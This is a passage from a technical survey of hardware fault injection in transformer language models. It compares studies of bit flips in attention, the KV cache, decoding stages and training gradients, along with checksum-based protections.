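The most detailed injection study inside attention also comes from training. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa by corrupting one number at a time in the result of a matrix multiplication. Each fault set the number to infinity or NaN, or flipped its most significant bit to make it nearly infinite. That bit is presumably the top exponent bit, since flipping the sign would not make a number larger. The study sampled about 5,000 positions, or 10% of each matrix, and counted how often the training loss became NaN, which the paper calls an untrainable state.

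The table gives the range across the four models. In each matrix, a row holds the numbers for one token. A column of the scores holds every token's score for one key, and a column of the heads' output holds one feature's value for every token.

| Injected into | How the error spread | Infinite | NaN | Nearly infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | one row throughout | 92–100% | 100% | 10–54% |
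| Keys | a column of scores, then many rows and columns | 86–100% | 100% | 14–50% |
| Values | a column of the heads' output, then many rows and columns | 100% | 100% | 1–6% |
| Scores | one row throughout | 55–100% | 55–100% | 0.2–11% |
| Heads' output | one row | 100% | 100% | 0.4–10% |

Among faults that occur before attention applies its weights to the values, a wrong key spreads furthest because it corrupts one score for every token that attends to it. If those scores are infinite, softmax turns each affected row into NaN. A wrong value does not change the scores or weights, but it corrupts one feature for many tokens, and the output projection then spreads that error to all of their features.

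For infinite and NaN scores, the 55% figures come from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, while BERT and RoBERTa reached 100%. Liang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the mask is probably the cause. The usual code for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo overwrites the score of every later token with a large negative number, which erases any fault there. These entries make up nearly half of the score matrix. BERT's code adds a negative number instead, which would leave a NaN in place.

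In BERT, an infinite score always made training fail, but a nearly infinite one did so in only 0.2% of cases, because softmax turned it into a weight of 1 and the loss stayed finite. A nearly infinite query or key is more likely to make training fail because the model multiplies it to get the scores, and the product can overflow to infinity. This doesn't account for GPT-Neo's 11% failure rate for nearly infinite scores, which the paper leaves unexplained.

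This ranking doesn't measure harm to the model's answers, because the NaN test misses every finite error, including a token attending entirely to the wrong place. Values look much safer than queries and keys by that test, but Sun, Zhu and colleagues found the value projection more critical than the query or key projection when they counted wrong answers.

#### How the protection works

Liang and colleagues then built ATTNChecker to find and correct these errors. The standard method stores two checksums for each column of a matrix, a plain sum and a weighted sum that multiplies the first entry by 1, the second by 2 and so on. If an error of $\delta$ lands in row $i$, the plain sum is wrong by $\delta$ and the weighted sum by $i\delta$, so dividing the second difference by the first gives the row. If the error is infinite, the division gives NaN and the method fails. ATTNChecker instead searches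 the column for the extreme value and rebuilds the correct one from the checksum and the remaining entries.

It can repair an error that has filled a row or a column, but not one that has spread over both. It therefore checks after the scores, after the heads' outputs and after the output projection. In tests with one error at a time, it detected and corrected every error. It added about 11% to the running time of attention and 7% to that of a whole training step. Its recovery overhead was up to 49 times lower than that of reloading a checkpoint, assuming that the system saves one at every step.

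The 100% figure applies to extreme errors in matrix products, which make up more than 99% of attention's arithmetic in these models. If the softmax calculation goes wrong, the next checksum won't detect the error, because the checksum is computed from the same wrong attention weights as the result.

### What a fault looks like from outside

Later checkers cover the softmax too, and they show which faults leave a visible trace. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FT-Transformer*, divide softmax errors into three kinds:

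- A wrong row maximum cancels out, because the same factor appears above and below the division.
- A wrong exponential changes the balance between tokens, so they check it precisely with a checksum.
- A wrong row sum rescales the whole row and leaves the balance unchanged, so they check only that the sum is in a plausible range.

The cancellation works only for modest errors. With a maximum of 30,000 in the four-token example, all four exponentials round to zero, and dividing zero by zero gives NaN.

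The range check is also loose. In the example, the correct sum after subtracting the maximum is 1.55, but any sum between 1 and 4 would pass. A wrong sum could multiply the head's output by anything from 0.39 to 1.55 without being detected. The upper limit is the number of tokens, so with 16,384 tokens a wrong sum could shrink the output almost to zero and still pass. Dai and colleagues report that their softmax check found about 97% of injected errors, with false alarms in 5.9% of cases.

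In *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) check the entire attention operation with one sum. They extend each value vector with one extra number, the sum of its entries. Attention averages this number along with the others, so in the output it should still equal the sum of the rest. They flipped single bits in the registers of a simulated accelerator and report that the check detected 96.9% to 98.9% of the faults. Some of the errors it missed were NaNs, probably because a comparison with NaN is always false.

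That detection rate is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. The output and the extra number use the same weights, so a wrong query or score changes both consistently. When the third score becomes 30,000, the output equals the third token's value vector and the extra number equals the sum of that vector's entries, so the check passes. Query registers hold a large share of the bits that could flip, and most faults there should have gone undetected. One possible explanation is that the experiment compared the checksum with the output of a fault-free run, which an accelerator in real use wouldn't have.

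Recomputing the result would catch this case. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a verifier recalculates attention in FP32 from the queries, keys and values and compares the result with the recorded output. An injected fault raised the discrepancy from 0.002 to 0.222. The fault was identical on every run, so repeating the calculation on the faulty system gave the same output. The verifier also tests whether each row of weights sums to 1, but that test alone would miss a corrupted score, since weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 also sum to 1. The verifier can't detect a fault in the projections because it starts from their results.

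### Fused kernels

Recomputation works from outside because it needs only attention's inputs and outputs, which are all a hook can reach on most current systems. FlashAttention, the usual way to run attention on GPUs, is a fused kernel that processes the keys and values in small pieces and never writes the full score matrix to memory. For each query it keeps a running maximum $m$, a running sum $\ell$ and a running output $o$. When it reaches a token with score $s$ and value $v$, it updates them as follows.

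$$m' = \max(m, s)$$

$$\ell' = \ell\,e^{m-m'} + e^{s-m'}$$

$$o' = o\,e^{m-m'} + v\,e^{s-m'}$$

At the end it divides $o$ by $\ell$. The scores exist only briefly in registers or other on-chip memory, and the normalised weights never exist as separate numbers.

Switching to an unfused version of attention, which Hugging Face calls "eager", exposes the scores, the mask and the weights, but it also changes the program under test. Jahan and colleagues even include a forced choice of kernel among the faults in their benchmark. The unfused version often stores scores in 16 bits, while FlashAttention accumulates them in 32, so the same bit position has a different meaning. It also adds numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change a token even without a fault, so the golden run must use the unfused version too.

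Memory is another obstacle. With 16,384 tokens and 32 heads, the FP16 score matrices take 17 GB in total, and the attention weights take another 17 GB. The unfused method that Dai and colleagues tested ran out of memory at this length on a 40 GB GPU.

The unfused version also lacks some of the places where a real fault could occur. Suppose an error enters the running output $o$ early, and a later token has a score 5 higher than any before it. The fused kernel multiplies $o$, including the error, by $e^{-5}$, which shrinks the error about 150-fold. The unfused version has no equivalent step.

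Chai and colleagues point out that instruction-level injection can reach these running values, but they report attention as a single component, so their results don't distinguish a wrong score from a wrong sum. An experimenter could also edit the kernel's source code to flip a bit at a chosen step, but would then have to maintain a modified kernel.

For a score fault, there is a simpler option. If the fault adds $\delta$ to one score, $p$ is the correct weight for that pair of tokens, $v$ is the attended token's value and $o$ is now the head's correct final output, the faulty output is

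$$o_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{o + p\,(e^{\delta}-1)\,v}{1 + p\,(e^{\delta}-1)}$$

With $p = 0.087$ and $\delta = 3$, this gives 2.44, as in the softmax example. A pre-hook on o_proj can apply the formula while the model keeps running FlashAttention. The hook needs only one row of scores to find $p$, and for a very large $\delta$ it can replace $o$ with $v$. The method doesn't cover faults in FlashAttention's running maximum, sum or output.

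### Disturbing the mask and removing heads

Some tools disturb attention in ways that no single bit flip would. GoldenTransformer, for example, can add noise to the mask or remove heads, though Howard used neither in the two published experiments. Jahan and colleagues imitate programming mistakes by weakening or removing the mask, swapping queries with keys, and leaving out the division by the square root of the key's length. With keys of length 64, leaving out the division multiplies every score by 8, which would raise the largest weight in the four-token example from 0.64 to 0.9997. Such a mistake recurs for every token in every pass, so injecting it can't be used to estimate the harm from a transient error.

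Removing heads shows which ones a model needs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a head's output to zero and measures how much accuracy drops. It calls a head task-specific if removing it badly hurts performance on one task but barely affects unrelated ones. The method goes back to Michel and colleagues in 2019. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they tested BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little.

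The choice of replacement affects the result. Zero may be an unusual input for the next layer, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tried this on two groups of heads, but replacing either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the method barely distinguished them. The paper uses zeros instead, and treats the result only as evidence of whether the model needs those heads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives every permitted token the same weight, which keeps the values but prevents the head from weighting some tokens more than others. In the four-token example, the output would be 2.5.

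Large models can lose many heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports the accuracy of a reasoning model with 1,920 heads on mathematics problems. It targets receiver heads, which attend mostly to a few earlier sentences.

| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 | no significant change | no significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

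The paper calls the drop at 256 heads small, though it is 11 to 15 points.

A head with a corrupted value or weight can add an enormous error to the residual stream, even if the model could do without that head. Removing a head doesn't test for this, because a removed head adds nothing. Removal is a better guide to the effect of a repair. If a checker finds NaN in one head's output and sets that output to zero, the model loses that head's contribution for one token in one layer, which is far less than the 128 heads that this model could lose without a significant drop.

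## When during text generation should the fault strike?

Attention can spread an error to later tokens within a single pass, and text generation can carry it into later passes. The same bit flip in the same layer can ruin an answer at one generation step and have no effect at another, so the injection point has to include the step as well as the tensor.

An error can reach later steps in two ways. It can change the token the model picks, which becomes the next step's input. It can also leave wrong keys and values in the KV cache, even if the model picks the right token. Suppose a hook corrupts the output of block 10 while the model processes the 20th token of its answer. Every later block computes that token's keys and values from the corrupted residual stream and stores them in the cache, and all later steps read them.

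A computation fault that doesn't alter the current token can still affect later tokens through errors in the key-value cache, unless it enters after the last block has computed its keys and values. Huang and colleagues write that decoding proceeds normally whenever the current token is unaltered. This is strictly true only of those late faults, though the cache errors left by earlier ones may be too small to matter. An experimenter can separate the effects of the token and the cache by replaying the faulty run twice, once with the token restored from the fault-free (golden) run and once with the cache entries restored from it.

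### Prefill, first token and decode

Most descriptions divide inference into two stages and count the first output token as part of prefill. LLMFI, Huang and colleagues' injector, generates that token in a separate pass and keeps only the KV cache from prefill, so a computation fault in prefill can reach the answer only through the cache. A prefill fault in the last block's MLP therefore can't affect the answer, whereas in ordinary inference the same fault at the last prompt token could change the first output token.

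LLMFI uses greedy decoding, which keeps the runs repeatable. A fault then changes the token chosen at a step only if it changes which token scores highest. If the top two tokens score 12 and 9, a fault that shifts each score by less than 1.5 can't change the choice. Under sampling, the same shift would slightly change the odds of both tokens, so greedy results may not match those of a service that samples.

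The table gives the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Each run had one fault at a random location, and each question had ten runs per setting.

| Stage where the fault starts | Computation fault | Memory fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84.00% | 84.00% |
| Prefill | 82.71% | 81.67% |
| First token | 79.35% | 83.11% |
| Decode | 84.00% | 84.00% |

A computation fault lowers the score by 4.65 points when it strikes at the first-token stage, but by only 1.29 in prefill. In the first-token pass, the damaged vector is the one that produces the answer. In prefill, it usually belongs to one of many prompt tokens and affects the answer only to the extent that attention draws on that token. Memory faults do more damage in prefill than at the first-token stage, as expected given how a wrong weight spreads errors across tokens.

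The decode row provides very little evidence about decoding, because the first generated token settles the answer to a BoolQ question and a fault at any later step comes too late to change it. Huang and colleagues point this out. Across their nine multiple-choice tasks, decode faults never changed a model's accuracy by more than about a quarter of a point, and they attribute such changes to noise in extracting the answer. Sun and colleagues score the options of a multiple-choice question directly instead of generating text, so their multiple-choice tests have no decode stage.

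### Longer answers

Decode faults matter when the answer is long. The next table gives the loss in accuracy, in points, averaged over the three models that Huang and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the loss from a computation fault, then the loss from a memory fault. MATH500 contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and MBPP is a set of short Python tasks.

| Task | Fault-free | Prefill | First token | Decode |
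|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.22% | 0.83 / 1.93 | 1.25 / 2.20 | 0.75 / 0.99 |
| MATH500 | 23.33% | 1.07 / 1.74 | 1.58 / 2.00 | 1.25 / 1.64 |
| HumanEval | 42.43% | 2.25 / 4.20 | 3.95 / 5.00 | 0.44 / 0.58 |
| MBPP | 36.42% | 1.23 / 1.94 | 1.83 / 2.59 | 0.25 / 0.42 |

On the two mathematics sets, a computation fault during decoding costs about as much as one in prefill.

Huang and colleagues probably underestimate the losses from decode faults on the programming tasks. They draw the step at random and allow up to 512 output tokens for HumanEval, and they acknowledge that some faults may land in irrelevant positions when the answer is much shorter. If a typical answer were 100 tokens long and the steps were spread evenly over 512, about four in five faults would strike after the answer had ended. A fault within the answer would then lower the score by about 2.3 points, roughly the same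 as in prefill. Drawing the step only from those in the golden run's answer would avoid the problem.

In the memory column, weight faults that started at the first generated token did more harm on all four tasks than those that started in prefill. The paper doesn't explain this result, which is unexpected because a fault that starts in prefill and persists should have the same effects and also damage the prompt's cache. The gaps are at most 0.8 points, so this may be noise, but it would be worth checking that the corrupted weight stays corrupted from one stage to the next.

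#### Critical steps

Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi at individual decode steps (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). The model was less likely to recover from faults at early steps, and memory faults were slightly more disruptive than computation faults. The researchers suggest that early tokens set the direction of the reasoning, while later ones refine it. Early memory faults are also harder to recover from because they leave the wrong weight in use for more steps.

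They then took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. Other problems showed the same pattern. Ten wrong answers in 100 runs are unlikely to be due to chance when neighbouring steps have almost none, so critical steps probably exist.

What makes a step critical is less clear. Huang and colleagues think critical steps produce tokens that anchor the reasoning, such as a number used in a calculation, rather than words like "the". Critical steps might instead be those where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, so that a small error can swap them. Logging the token and the gap between the top two scores at each step of the golden run would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a campaign that picks one random step per run will mostly miss the critical steps,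 so the average effect it measures will be mild.

### Which stage matters most?

Faults don't arrive equally often in each stage, so their frequency matters as well as the loss per fault. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues found that processing the prompt and producing the first token took between 0.6% and 8.3% of the running time on an A100 GPU and no more than 2% on an H100, for answers of 60 or 180 tokens. If soft errors strike at random times, more than nine in ten arrive during decoding.

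Suppose the first token takes 2% of the time on a GSM8K problem. Even if every fault in that 2% did as much harm as one in LLMFI's first-token stage (1.25 points), decode faults, at 0.75 points each, would account for about 97% of the expected loss. Decode faults can therefore cause most of the harm in long answers even though decoding is the least sensitive stage, but they cause none on a yes/no question that ends after one token.

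*FT2* also makes the stronger claim that errors during first-token generation have a negligible effect, which seems to contradict LLMFI. When Sun, Zhu and colleagues injected faults into OPT-6.7B throughout its answers to SQuAD questions, flips in the exponent bits gave a wrong answer 8.56% of the time. When they injected faults only during the first token and replaced any NaN with zero, the rate was at most 0.41%. Because both the stage and the NaN handling changed, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the stage.

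The two studies also use "first token" for different things. In *FT2* it includes the whole prompt, so if the fault's position is uniformly random, nearly all faults land on earlier prompt tokens. That is much closer to what LLMFI calls prefill. The tasks also differ. Sun, Zhu and colleagues accept any wording with the right meaning, and they note that the first token of an open-ended answer is often a word like "the". On BoolQ, the first token is the whole answer. I expect both results would hold if each injector ran the other's test.

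*ReaLM* (Xie et al.) reports that prefill is more sensitive than decoding. Its experiments set the number of faults by a bit error rate, so a stage that computes more numbers receives more flips. Prefill computes results for every prompt token at once. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token summary, it produces about ten times as many numbers as decoding and receives about ten times as many flips. The finding therefore applies to whole stages under a given error rate, while LLMFI's applies to single faults. To compare the two, an experimenter would need the prompt and answer lengths.

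### Faults in the KV cache

The faults described so far corrupt the cache indirectly, through a wrong calculation or weight, but bits in the cache itself can also flip. To simulate this, the injection has to come after the model writes a cache entry and before the next step reads it, because writing the correct value would erase an earlier flip. The fault then normally lasts until the request ends.

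The cache can take up more memory than the weights. For $B$ requests of $T$ tokens each, in a model with $N$ blocks and $H$ key/value heads of width $d$, a 16-bit cache needs

$$4\,B\,N\,H\,d\,T \text{ bytes}$$

because each token has both keys and values, at two bytes per number. Gao, Deng and colleagues, in *On the Dependable Operation of Key-Value Caches in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, give the example of LLaMA2-7B serving 128 requests of 4,096 tokens. Its cache would hold about 275 billion bytes, roughly 20 times as much as its weights.

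#### One flip at a time

Huang and colleagues injected single faults into the key-value cache while testing models on the ARC science questions. Accuracy fell by 0.23 points in DeepSeek-7B and 0.78 points in Phi. A weight fault during prefill lowered Phi's accuracy by 1.38 points. They conclude that the cache is generally more resilient than the weights. Keys and values were about equally sensitive, at 84.16% and 84.28%.

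That ranking is per fault. In the 128-request example, a random memory fault is 20 times as likely to hit the cache as the weights, but a cache fault normally harms one request, while a weight fault can harm all 128. If Phi's losses applied to that example, weight faults would still do roughly ten times as much total damage as cache faults.

Phi scored 82.50% with faults in the cache of layer 8, but 73.33% with faults in the cache of layer 9. Huang and colleagues suggest that some layers' caches hold more of the important context. But these scores fit poorly with the average loss. If the mean loss over 32 layers is 0.78 points, the losses add up to about 25 points. Layers 8 and 9 alone would account for nearly 15 of those, leaving only about a third of a point for each of the other 30 layers.

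Perhaps the layer test used a harsher fault or a small sample. The paper doesn't report the number of runs for this test, but both scores are consistent with 120 runs, with 99 and 88 correct answers. With samples that small, a 9-point gap between two adjacent layers out of 32 could easily be chance. Repeating the test on layers 8 and 9 with new questions would take little compute and would settle this.

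#### Hundreds of flips at a time

Gao and colleagues found far worse damage in the FP16 key-value caches of Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. Without faults, Mistral answered 63.5% of 170 multiple-choice questions on world religions correctly, and LLaMA2 answered 45.3%. The researchers then flipped a random bit in one of every 10,000 cached numbers. Accuracy fell to 6.16% for Mistral and 4.73% for LLaMA2 when the faults were in the keys, and to similar levels when they were in the values. At ten times that fault rate, neither model answered any question correctly. These scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because much of the output was unreadable and contained no answer.

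This doesn't contradict the small losses in LLMFI, because the number of flips is so different. Mistral's key cache holds 32,768 numbers per token, so flipping a bit in one of every 10,000 numbers means about 330 flips for a 100-token question. About 20 of those would hit the top exponent bit.

When Gao and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit, both models failed completely even at the lowest rate. Flipping the next bit down, bit 13, also harmed Mistral but hardly affected LLaMA2. This flip shrinks most numbers but multiplies those from 2 up to 256 by 256, so a key of 3 becomes 768. Mistral's keys tend to be larger than its values and larger than LLaMA2's keys, which explains why its key cache was more fragile than its value cache. LLaMA2's keys and values differed little.

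Unlike Huang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found all layers about equally sensitive. They flipped only bit 13, in up to 1% of a layer's cached values, so each run averaged over many positions. LLMFI's single flips could reveal differences that this averaging hides, but their results are much noisier.

Gao and colleagues also kept the number of flips constant while varying how many fell in the prompt's part of the cache and how many in the generated part. Accuracy fell further as more of the flips went into the prompt. They attribute this to a damaged question being harder to answer. Timing probably contributes too, because errors in the prompt's entries are present from the start of the answer, while an error in a generated entry can affect only later tokens, and the model may already have given its chosen letter by then.

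#### Blocks shared between requests

A cache fault can affect later requests as well as the current one. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions. By default, vLLM stores the keys and values for this shared beginning once, in blocks of 16 tokens, and reuses them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, also by Yamamoto and Matsuura, measures how far one bit flip in the cached values spreads.

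In preliminary runs, a flip in a shared block changed the output in about 64% of trials, compared with about 7% for other blocks. A trial counts as changed if any of its requests changes, so a flip in a block read by several requests has more chances to change the trial. That can't explain the whole difference, because in the main experiment on Qwen3-8B a flip changed about 45% of the individual requests that shared the block. Some of the other blocks may not have been read after the flip.

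In 120 trials, the fault never changed the output of a request with a different beginning. Among requests that shared the block, the effect persisted over the next 100 requests, as expected when nothing rewrites the stored value. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit altered 32% of Qwen3-8B's later outputs, and flipping the top exponent bit altered 91%. An output counted as altered if any token changed, so most of the mildly changed outputs may still be acceptable answers.

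In a fault model, the duration of a cache fault therefore depends on the serving software. A campaign that clears the cache after every prompt measures the harm to one request but not to any later ones.

### Decoding settings and prompts

Beam search can drop a bad token that greedy decoding would keep, because beam search keeps several partial answers and ranks them by the product of their token probabilities. Suppose a fault gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and leaves the right one with 0.05. The fault is then gone, and at each of the next two steps the best token has a probability of 0.2 after the wrong token and 0.9 after the right one. The partial answer with the wrong token now has a probability of $0.9\times0.2^2=0.036$, and the one with the right token ranks higher, at $0.05\times0.9^2=0.0405$.

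Sun and colleagues compared greedy decoding with beam search of width six on translation and summarisation, using two-bit computation faults. Beam search was consistently more resilient in the two fine-tuned models, ALMA-7B and the summariser, but the differences in the general-purpose models were not statistically significant. A width of two gave nearly all the benefit, and wider beams only took longer. Sun and colleagues left out memory faults, which affect every step and would have dominated the results. Beam search should help much less against memory faults, since the same wrong weight damages all the candidates.

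Sun and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. On GSM8K, computation faults during the reasoning barely changed the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B or Falcon3-7B. With memory faults, the models kept about 90% of their fault-free accuracy, still better than when a prompt told them to output only the final number. They conclude that a model can sometimes recover from wrong tokens while it reasons.

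For computation faults, this comparison partly reflects timing. With reasoning switched on, faults struck only the reasoning tokens. With it switched off, they all struck the answer. Reasoning also takes longer. If it turns a 5-token answer into a 200-token one, the run is exposed to soft errors for about 40 times as long, so each fault would have to be 40 times less harmful for the total harm to stay the same. The finding supports the claim that reasoning helps a model survive a given fault, but it doesn't yet show that reasoning leads to fewer wrong answers on a machine with a given error rate.

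The prompt also affects how much faults reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues varied the number of worked examples before each ARC question and injected computation faults at Phi's first-token stage. Accuracy under faults rose from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten, while fault-free accuracy stayed fairly stable. If fault-free accuracy stayed near 85.2%, ten examples roughly halved the loss, from about 6.7 points to 3.4. They don't identify the cause. The examples may make the model more confident in the right option, or they may only establish the answer's format, so that the scoring script can still read the model's output despite the fault.

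This complicates comparisons between tasks in the same study. Huang and colleagues follow Microsoft's settings, which put ten examples in the prompt for ARC, two for BoolQ and none for HumanEval. Some of the difference in resilience between these tasks could therefore come from the prompts. Running every task with the same few example counts would show how much.

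## How does the design change when the model is being trained?

During inference, a transient computation fault affects only the current request, or at worst the requests that share its cache. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error that lasts a microsecond can permanently change the model. The experimenter must therefore watch the model for much longer, and also has more places to inject a fault.

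### From a gradient to a weight

A training step begins with a forward pass over a batch of text. The model's predictions give a loss, a number that is lower when the predictions are better. The backward pass then works from the last block to the first and computes gradients, which measure how much the loss changes per small change in each number. For a linear layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and outputs $Y = XW$, it performs two matrix multiplications:

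$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W^\top \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

An error in a layer's input gradient $\partial L/\partial X$ propagates to every earlier layer, while an error in its weight gradient $\partial L/\partial W$ affects only that layer's weights.

The optimiser turns weight gradients into new weights. AdamW, the usual choice for LLMs, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of $g^2$:

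$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g \qquad\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

AdamW then changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It also shrinks each weight slightly, which doesn't matter here. The averages $m$ and $v$ are a second way for a fault to affect later steps. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.001, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, and a fault multiplies one number by 1,000 a single time.

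| Corrupted number | Next change in the weight | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.2 times normal | overshoots by about 30 normal steps in total, then learns at 3% of normal speed and regains half speed after about 5,800 steps |
| Average gradient $m$ | 900 times normal | overshoots by about 9,000 normal steps in total |
| Average squared gradient $v$ | 0.03 times normal | regains half speed after about 5,800 steps |

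Most training runs also clip gradients, shrinking them all by the same factor when their overall size (the norm) exceeds a limit. Clipping can soften the gradient fault but not the other two, because it happens before the optimiser updates its averages. Two studies can also get different results for the same fault if their optimiser settings differ. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the same gradient fault makes the weight's next change only 0.45 times its normal size, and the weight regains half its normal speed after about 190 steps.

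None of the injection studies below corrupts $m$ or $v$ directly. Tyagi and colleagues list an earlier study that did, a 2025 campaign of over 300,000 runs by Pengfei Yu and colleagues.

Communication between devices is another injection point. In data-parallel training, each GPU processes different text and the GPUs average their weight gradients. An error that enters before the averaging reaches every copy of the model, so the copies still match and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. An error in one GPU's result after the averaging makes its weights differ from the others', which a checksum can detect. Communication faults may be rare. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and saw none, probably because the links have their own error checks.

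### Immediate and lasting damage in TrainSDC

During training, Xia and colleagues injected faults into layer 20 of SmolLM2-135M between steps 1,222 and 2,035, and into layer 5 of NanoChat-GPT-124M between steps 955 and 1,907. At 1% of those steps, or eight to ten per run, they picked 100,000 numbers in one module's output, or in the gradient of that output, and flipped four random bits in each. In a 16-bit format, this would flip the top exponent bit in about 25,000 of those numbers. No particle strike does that, so the experiment ranks locations under stress but doesn't estimate a real failure rate.

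They compared the loss $L$ of each faulty run with that of a clean run in two ways, where $t_f$ is the first faulty step and $T$ the last step of the run:

$$D_{\text{max}} = \max_{t_f\le t\le T}\big(L_{\text{fault}}(t)-L_{\text{clean}}(t)\big) \qquad D_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{fault}}(T)-L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

They also repeated the clean run, since training on GPUs isn't perfectly repeatable, and divided each measure by the largest difference between any two clean runs. For SmolLM2, that difference was 0.0093 at any step and 0.00046 at the final step. For NanoChat, it was 0.0032 and 0.00039. A score above 1 means the difference was larger than any between clean runs. Scores on the two measures can't be compared directly, because in SmolLM2 a score of 10 means a loss gap of 0.093 on the first measure and 0.0046 on the second.

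The modules ranked differently on the two measures. Faults in the values, the MLP and the block's output caused the largest immediate rises in loss, which then mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys that enter attention barely changed the loss at first but left the largest final deviations. Faults in the normalisation outputs caused both large immediate rises and large final deviations. NanoChat normalises its queries and keys after projecting them, which absorbs errors from the projection, but faults injected after that normalisation still had some of the most lasting effects.

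To trace the errors, they measured the relative error of each later tensor $x$:

$$R_x = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{fault}}-x_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}{\lVert x_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

An $R_x$ of 1 means the error is as large as the tensor. Query and key errors shrank sharply at the softmax and again at the residual addition, while errors from the values and the MLP reached the residual stream at full size. This fits how softmax works, since a wrong score produces an output that looks normal but has the wrong content.

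It is less clear why the quiet faults last longer. Xia and colleagues say that the altered attention keeps influencing later updates, but the fault is gone after one step, so the influence must pass through the weights or the optimiser's averages. Clipping may explain part of it. A huge error in the MLP can produce a huge gradient norm, and clipping then shrinks the whole update, including the part that was correct. A query error produces gradients of ordinary size, which are not clipped and move the weights in the wrong direction. Logging the gradient norm at each faulty step would test this.

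The forward ranking held in three checks on SmolLM2: a fault rate of 0.1% (about one faulty step), a different layer, and corrupting 1% of each tensor instead of a fixed 100,000 numbers. The last check was necessary because SmolLM2-135M's keys have 192 numbers per token and its gate outputs have 1,536, so a fixed count corrupts eight times as large a share of the keys as of the gate outputs. The "final" results were still measured at most about 950 steps after the first fault, a small part of a full training run.

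### Why small gradients are fragile

By contrast, most faults in the backward pass did similarly large damage wherever they were injected. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gradients.

Small numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so more of the possible exponent flips enlarge them. In BF16, only two of the eight exponent flips enlarge 0.5. A gradient of $2^{-30}$, about one billionth, has the exponent field 01100001, and five flips enlarge it. One of those flips multiplies the gradient by 65,536, whereas flipping the same bit in 0.5 divides it by 65,536.

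As a remedy, they multiply the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and then divide the gradients by $2^{15}$ before clipping. They choose the factor with a formula that sums the squared enlargement from flipping each exponent bit. The top bit contributes about $10^{77}$, so the formula mainly favors factors that raise gradients to 2 or more, where flipping the top bit shrinks them. With a factor of $2^{15}$, only gradients above about 0.00006 reach 2, so a top-bit flip can still enlarge smaller ones.

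The protection experiments also show which faults caused the lasting damage. Xia and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights with 813 injections per run, about half of them in the forward pass. The table gives the final loss deviation for runs in which each injection corrupted ten numbers.

| Protection | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | 0.0230 |
| Recomputing queries and keys | 0.0169 | 0.0215 |
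| Monitoring the residual stream | 0.0144 | 0.0198 |
| Scaling the gradients | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| All three | about 0 | about 0 |

Scaling the gradients alone removed at least 95% of the final deviation, while protecting the queries and keys removed almost none. Gradient faults therefore caused nearly all the lasting harm at this intensity, and the query/key result only ranks forward faults against each other. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per injection, training broke down both without protection and with gradient scaling alone, but all three protections together kept the deviation to about 0.0006.

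### Flips inside matrix instructions

Altenbernd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different injector. They trained Llama-type models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU and flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions, restoring the register after each instruction. Ten fault-free runs of the smallest model, each from a different random start, reached an average loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps, with a spread of 0.006.

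Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. With faults in one of every ten steps, flipping bit 10 or 11 of a BF16 number raised the loss, and flipping bit 12, 13 or 14 produced NaN. Flipping bit 12 or 13 shrinks a typical weight, but it can still cause NaN because it multiplies a number from 2 up to 4 by $2^{32}$ or $2^{64}$, and activations of that size are common.

Faults in the forward pass hardly changed the final loss. Faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and sometimes to infinity. Clipping multiplies each gradient by the limit divided by the norm, so an infinite norm sets the gradients to zero. The batch then contributes nothing, and the optimiser updates the weights using only its old average $m$. The norm can be infinite even when every gradient is finite, because squaring a number above about $1.8\times10^{19}$ overflows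 FP32. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient made $v$ infinite. Further averaging could not make it finite again, so training stalled.

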